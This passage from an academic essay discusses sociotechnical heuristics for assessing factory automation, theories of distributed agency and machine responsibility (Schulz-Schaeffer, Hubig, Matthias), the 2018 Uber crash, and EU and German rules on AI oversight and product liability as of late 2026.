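Huchler describes a goal but no procedure for reaching it. *Heuristik 4.0* (Herrmann and Nierhoff, 2019) offers a procedure based on eight "heuristics", rules of thumb for judging how well a digital system fits the work around it. The heuristics are meant for planners, managers, machine operators and the operators' representatives. In their chapter of the volume, Herrmann and Nierhoff show how to use them in an interview with a system's designer. The interviewer asks whether the system satisfies each heuristic and, if it does not, whether the designer left the feature out on purpose or overlooked it.

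To develop the heuristics, Herrmann and Nierhoff collected 174 design criteria from research in fields such as usability, job design and privacy. Five experts grouped these into 13 heuristics. Six experts then tried to match the heuristics to 223 problems from nine earlier projects, mostly in health care and education, and placed 199 (89 per cent) with reasonable confidence. After merging the 13 heuristics into eight, the researchers repeated the matching with five experts and 82 problems from industry. For every problem, at least two experts rated one heuristic as a good fit.

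These trials show that the categories are broad enough to cover known problems but, as Herrmann and Nierhoff acknowledge, not that someone using the list would have discovered them. Until then, mainly the experts who had helped develop the heuristics had used them, and the version with 50 detailed sub-rules was too unwieldy for anyone else. In *Validating a Sociotechnical Heuristic Evaluation Method*, Thewes, Kluge and Herrmann (2019) set out to examine how useful the method is, including for people who don't specialise in this kind of design.

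Herrmann and Nierhoff also tried the heuristics on demonstration systems at the Future Work Lab of a Fraunhofer institute. In one of these, a single operator looks after several machines that run by themselves, and a smartwatch reports when a machine has finished or has a fault. They judged it as follows:

| Heuristic | Assessment of the smartwatch system |
|---|---|
| Traceability | Unclear whether messages show how urgent a fault is; operators get no feedback on how their workload compares with others' |
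| Flexibility | Good: simple rules determine who receives which message, and a smartphone works too |
| Communication support | Unclear who takes charge of a fault, and whether an overloaded operator can call for help |
| Information exchange | Unclear whether managers can use the data to check how quickly operators react |
| Balance | Less monotonous watching, but stress if several machines need attention at once |
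| Compatibility | Weak: no known opportunities for learning |
| Efficient task allocation | Good: one person can serve several machines |
| Supportive technology | Good choice of devices, but unclear whether they can be used to request help |

Many entries are open questions, partly because this was a demonstration rather than a working factory. A works council could ask management the same questions before the company buys such a system, which would help with the lack of information Gerst describes.

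The heuristics can also conflict. Herrmann and Nierhoff suggest preventing overload by sending each message to the nearest free operator. The software then needs data on where all the operators are and what they are doing, which would also serve the algorithmic control that Gerst fears.

Herrmann and Nierhoff expect operators of autonomous systems to work mainly through short "interventions". If a machine reports that a workpiece is overheating, for example, the operator might increase the coolant flow for a few minutes to finish the part before changing the tool. If this keeps working, the company can build the adjustment into the machine's settings. The operator needs a record of what led to the fault and permission to experiment, so machine and worker can both become more autonomous. Machine learning might eventually make such adjustments itself, but it needs data from many comparable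 cases, and machines grow less alike as each goes through its own repairs. Until then, interventions give operators some of the practice that automation takes away, if faults occur often enough.

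## Who is responsible when a machine decides?

Operators who take over from a machine may also be held responsible for what it did. Whether that is fair depends on how much of the work they still decided. The sociologist Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer offers a way to determine how much they decided, and the philosopher Christoph Hubig asks whether the machine could be responsible for what they did not.

### How people and machines share an action

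Schulz-Schaeffer divides every action into three dimensions. The effective dimension is the work that changes something in the world, the regulative dimension is the guidance of that work according to a plan, and the intentional dimension is the goal from which the plan follows. People who make filter coffee by hand provide all three. If they use a coffee machine, they still choose the goal, but the machine pours the water and regulates the flow.

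Sociologists call this distributed agency, meaning that people and machines each carry out part of an action. On this view, a machine's autonomy depends on its share of a particular action, so nobody can determine it by examining the machine alone. Brödner denies that machines are autonomous, but his position is compatible with this view because he asks who sets the rules, while Schulz-Schaeffer asks who does which part of the action.

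Schulz-Schaeffer distinguishes three reasons for using technology: to save labour, to get a better result and to do something new. The machine's share grows from the first to the third. His examples come mostly from everyday life, but the same steps occur at work, for example when a production planner has to deliver a factory's orders on time.

At first the planner writes the sequence of jobs, and software only sends each job to the right machine, which saves labour. The software steers the work, that is, it keeps the work in line with the plan. The planner keeps control, which for Schulz-Schaeffer means being able to notice a departure from the plan and intervene. Planners who could do the job by hand will soon see when something goes wrong.

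Next, the company buys software that uses live data on deliveries and machine wear to work out a better sequence than the planner could. To check each decision, the planner would need the ability that the software was meant to supply. Even simple machines cause this difficulty. A banknote counter gets through a thousand notes a minute, which is too fast for its users to follow, so they can test it beforehand but then have to trust its count.

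Suppose the software postpones maintenance on a press to get a rush order out. The planner set the goal of punctual delivery, but the software decided how much risk of a breakdown to accept for it, and the planner might have decided differently. Whoever chooses the means to a goal therefore also decides part of what the goal is. Schulz-Schaeffer gives the example of a route-planning program that picks the faster train connection despite its riskier change, when the traveller wanted above all to arrive on time.

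In the third form, the technology makes new goals possible. If the software can plan and price tiny orders, the company may start selling single custom parts, and the planner then works towards a goal nobody at the plant had considered. It is hard to say where this goal came from. Schulz-Schaeffer imagines a hiker with an empty bottle who passes a spring and fills the bottle for later. Perhaps the hiker already wanted to avoid thirst and the bottle was just a means. But people have many possible goals at any moment, and the bottle may be the reason the hiker pursued this one. Schulz-Schaeffer thinks both descriptions fit actual cases and does not choose between them.

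The chapter contains no workplace observations, so it cannot show how often software changes companies' goals. Its distinction between steering and control is more useful, because laws on human oversight often treat them as the same thing.

Schulz-Schaeffer compares trust in such software with trust in a lawyer or a doctor, who also plans on someone else's behalf and knows better than that person how to reach their goal. The comparison omits the important fact that the planner cannot hold the scheduling software to professional duties or sue it for negligence, as a client can with a lawyer.

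### Can the machine be responsible?

Suppose the press breaks during the rush order and injures an operator. Hubig lists seven questions that people need to settle before they can say who is responsible:

| Question | Possible answers in this case |
|---|---|
| Who? | The planner, the managers, the company, the software's developers, or people and software together |
| For what? | The injury, the decision to let software schedule maintenance, or the way developers trained it |
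| In what domain? | Moral, legal, economic or political |
| By what standard? | Personal values, laws or technical norms |
| Before whom? | One's own conscience, the injured operator, a court or a safety authority |
| For what period? | The past accident or the prevention of future ones |
| Over what area? | One press, or every factory that uses the software |

Disputes often arise because people answer different questions. A court may order the developers to pay although nobody thinks they behaved badly.

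Hubig then gives five criteria for responsibility. Responsible agents act under rules that they have set or accepted, and they understand their situation well enough to judge some outcomes as better than others. They cause what happens, and they can control an action while carrying it out, for instance by changing or abandoning it. They can also justify both their goals and their choice of means.

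Agents who meet all five have "strong" responsibility, which Hubig says machines lack. He accepts that machines can have "weak" responsibility for choices people delegate to them, but those people remain responsible for delegating. A court could also treat a machine as if it were responsible, only to make it easier to compensate a victim.

He bases this on a distinction between three levels of autonomy. A system with operative autonomy chooses the means to a fixed purpose, as when a car adjusts its braking to the road. A system with strategic autonomy also chooses purposes within general goals. His example is software that runs a whole plant and takes account of late deliveries, likely breakdowns and the limits of the workers' endurance. The scheduling software in the case above also has strategic autonomy. Moral autonomy means accepting or rejecting the principles behind those goals, and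 nobody can delegate this to a machine.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent has strong responsibility only if it accepts rules and goals as its own and can justify them.
2. This requires self-consciousness, because the agent has to regard itself as someone who could also reject them.
3. AI systems can represent rules, and even themselves, but cannot accept or reject rules in this sense.
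4. AI systems therefore have no strong responsibility.
5. People decide what to delegate to these systems and remain responsible for that decision.
6. Responsibility for what the systems do therefore leads back to people and organisations.

The third step is the least secure. Hubig credits machines with more than Brödner does. He grants them an elementary consciousness because they turn sensor data into representations of things to seek or avoid. They can also report that they lack information for a task. But he thinks they could never say that they turned down a chance to learn a skill because they rejected the principles behind it. Language models can now produce such sentences, and their developers train them to refuse some tasks on stated principles. Hubig could reply that this only simulates acceptance of principles, but then no behaviour could count against his claim, and the same is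 true of Brödner's.

He adds that no system can have a complete model of itself, because the model never includes the act of modelling. This is also true of people, so this limit does not distinguish them from machines.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that even if machines are not responsible for what they do, people may not be either. In his view, people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. The makers and operators of a learning machine often cannot, so there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible.

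The objection is strong because Hubig's own criteria support it. The planner did not choose to postpone the maintenance and had no practical way to notice the mistake. The developers built a general method and never considered this press. If responsibility requires control, the planner and the developers fail to qualify, just as the software fails to qualify because it does not accept its own rules.

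Hubig can reply that people are still responsible for the decision to delegate. A company that lets unpredictable software schedule maintenance knows it is taking a risk, and it deserves blame if it skipped tests or ignored warnings. This reply works less well if everyone took reasonable care and an accident still surprised them. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame, but someone can still pay compensation, explain what happened and prevent a repeat. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci make similar distinctions in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The remaining gap in responsibility mainly concerns blame, and societies already live with accidents for which nobody is to blame.

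Hubig also considers who should pay. One option is the "electronic person", a legal construct that the European Parliament proposed in 2017. Victims could sue it, and everyone involved with the machine would contribute to its fund. Another is to extend liability without fault, which already applies to people who keep a car. He also wants developers to disclose how they train their systems, and he wants everyone involved to work out a "responsibility network" that records who delegated what to whom.

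### Working beside a system one cannot question

Hubig doubts that people and machines really interact. When people interact, each forms expectations about what the other expects, and they correct these by talking. A planner who asks a colleague to hurry an order assumes that the colleague will not skip maintenance, and the colleague can ask if in doubt. Machines instead find patterns in recorded behaviour and sort people into types of user. Hubig therefore calls this "co-action", in which person and machine produce a result together but form their expectations separately.

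Co-action works as long as the machine behaves as people expect, but fails when people change their minds without any outward sign or exploit the machine. If self-driving cars minimised injuries in unavoidable crashes, for example, they would tend to steer into the best-protected vehicles, which would give people a reason to drive poorly protected ones. Hubig also points out that human judgement draws on experiences such as regret and on arguments with others about what is right, while machines rely on statistics from their training.

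He wrote that real communication with such systems was not in sight. This has changed, since users can now tell an AI agent what they expect, and it can ask them questions. But users still cannot check how training has shaped the agent's behaviour.

Hubig warns that people may hand decisions to machines to escape responsibility, and gives the example of drones that identify enemy fighters. Conversely, a worker near the machine can be blamed for its decisions. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a worker a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, the worker absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

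In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone. Investigators thought an attentive driver could probably have prevented the death, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to counter the inattention that automation causes. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

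The driver was at fault, but the company had designed a job that people could be expected to do badly, given Bainbridge's work on the ironies of automation. A worker's position is even weaker when software makes the plan and the worker carries it out. Schulz-Schaeffer notes that a navigation device only plans the route while the driver does the driving. An operator who follows an assistance system's instructions is in the same position, and an error in the plan can look like the operator's mistake.

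### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses this problem for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its results, override them and stop the system. Article 26 requires "deployers", the organisations that use the system, to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it becomes dangerous. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

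Neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Type of high-risk system | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| AI for listed uses, including hiring workers, evaluating them or assigning tasks by their behaviour | 2 December 2027 |
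| AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Articles 14 and 26 will not apply directly; equivalents of Article 14 and some other rules should enter machinery law by 2 August 2028 |

The change for machinery matters most for factories. According to the amending regulation's introduction, the Commission must carry the AI Act's design requirements into machinery law, but the list of rules to carry over does not include Article 26. Unless the Commission adds employers' duties to train and support overseers, those duties would have to come from general workplace safety law. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body, points out that machinery law's own essential safety requirements still apply in the meantime.

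These rules will not apply to many factory systems. The European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude software meant only to improve performance or automate a process. The scheduling software would therefore probably not be high-risk, even though its decision led to an injury. Models already on sale when the rules start are also exempt until their makers change the design significantly.

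Where Article 14 does apply, it should make a worker's right of veto more useful than Gerst feared. But a stop button helps little if the company bought the system because no person can perform as well. In such cases, testing the system before use will protect people better than having an operator watch it. Naming an overseer could even make that person easier to blame if the company doesn't provide the training and authority that Article 26 requires.

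The law on compensation has moved towards one of Hubig's options. Under the new EU Product Liability Directive, software and AI systems count as products, and their makers are liable for defects even if they were not careless. According to DIHK's *Product liability extended*, the directive abolishes liability caps and requires parties to disclose evidence. Courts may also presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one. The EU did not create an electronic person, so victims still claim from companies and people.

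The Bundestag passed the German version in October 2026 (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and it takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). The old law still covers products that came onto the market before that date (BVMed, *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), so it applies to nearly every machine now in a German factory.

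The injured operator would have to show that the scheduling software was less safe than people were entitled to expect. A bad decision alone does not prove this. The directive also normally excuses makers from liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This exception covers some of the surprises that worried Matthias, so part of the gap he described remains open.

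German workers depend less on such claims than other victims do. Since 1884 statutory accident insurance has compensated them for injuries at work, whoever was to blame. German labour courts also limit what employees owe their employer for damage they cause at work. Employees usually pay nothing for slight negligence and only a share for ordinary negligence. These rules do not protect them from a warning, dismissal or criminal charges, so they can still become the crumple zone and take the blame for a machine's failure.

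The German parliament strengthened works councils in 2021 through the Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz. Employers must inform the works council in good time when they plan to use AI in work processes. A council that has to assess AI no longer needs to prove that it requires an outside expert, but it must still agree on the details with the employer. The council's rights over guidelines for hiring, transfers and dismissals also apply when AI draws them up.

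The 2021 law does not give works councils a general veto over AI, but they have an older right of co-determination over technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance, which covers much workplace software. A council could use this right to limit who sees the data that the scheduling software collects on operators. Before the software is installed, the council could also ask, with an expert's help, who may postpone maintenance and who answers for the result. Hubig wanted people who work with such systems to be able to discuss their design as well as how to operate them, and the 2021 law gives works councils some means to do this.
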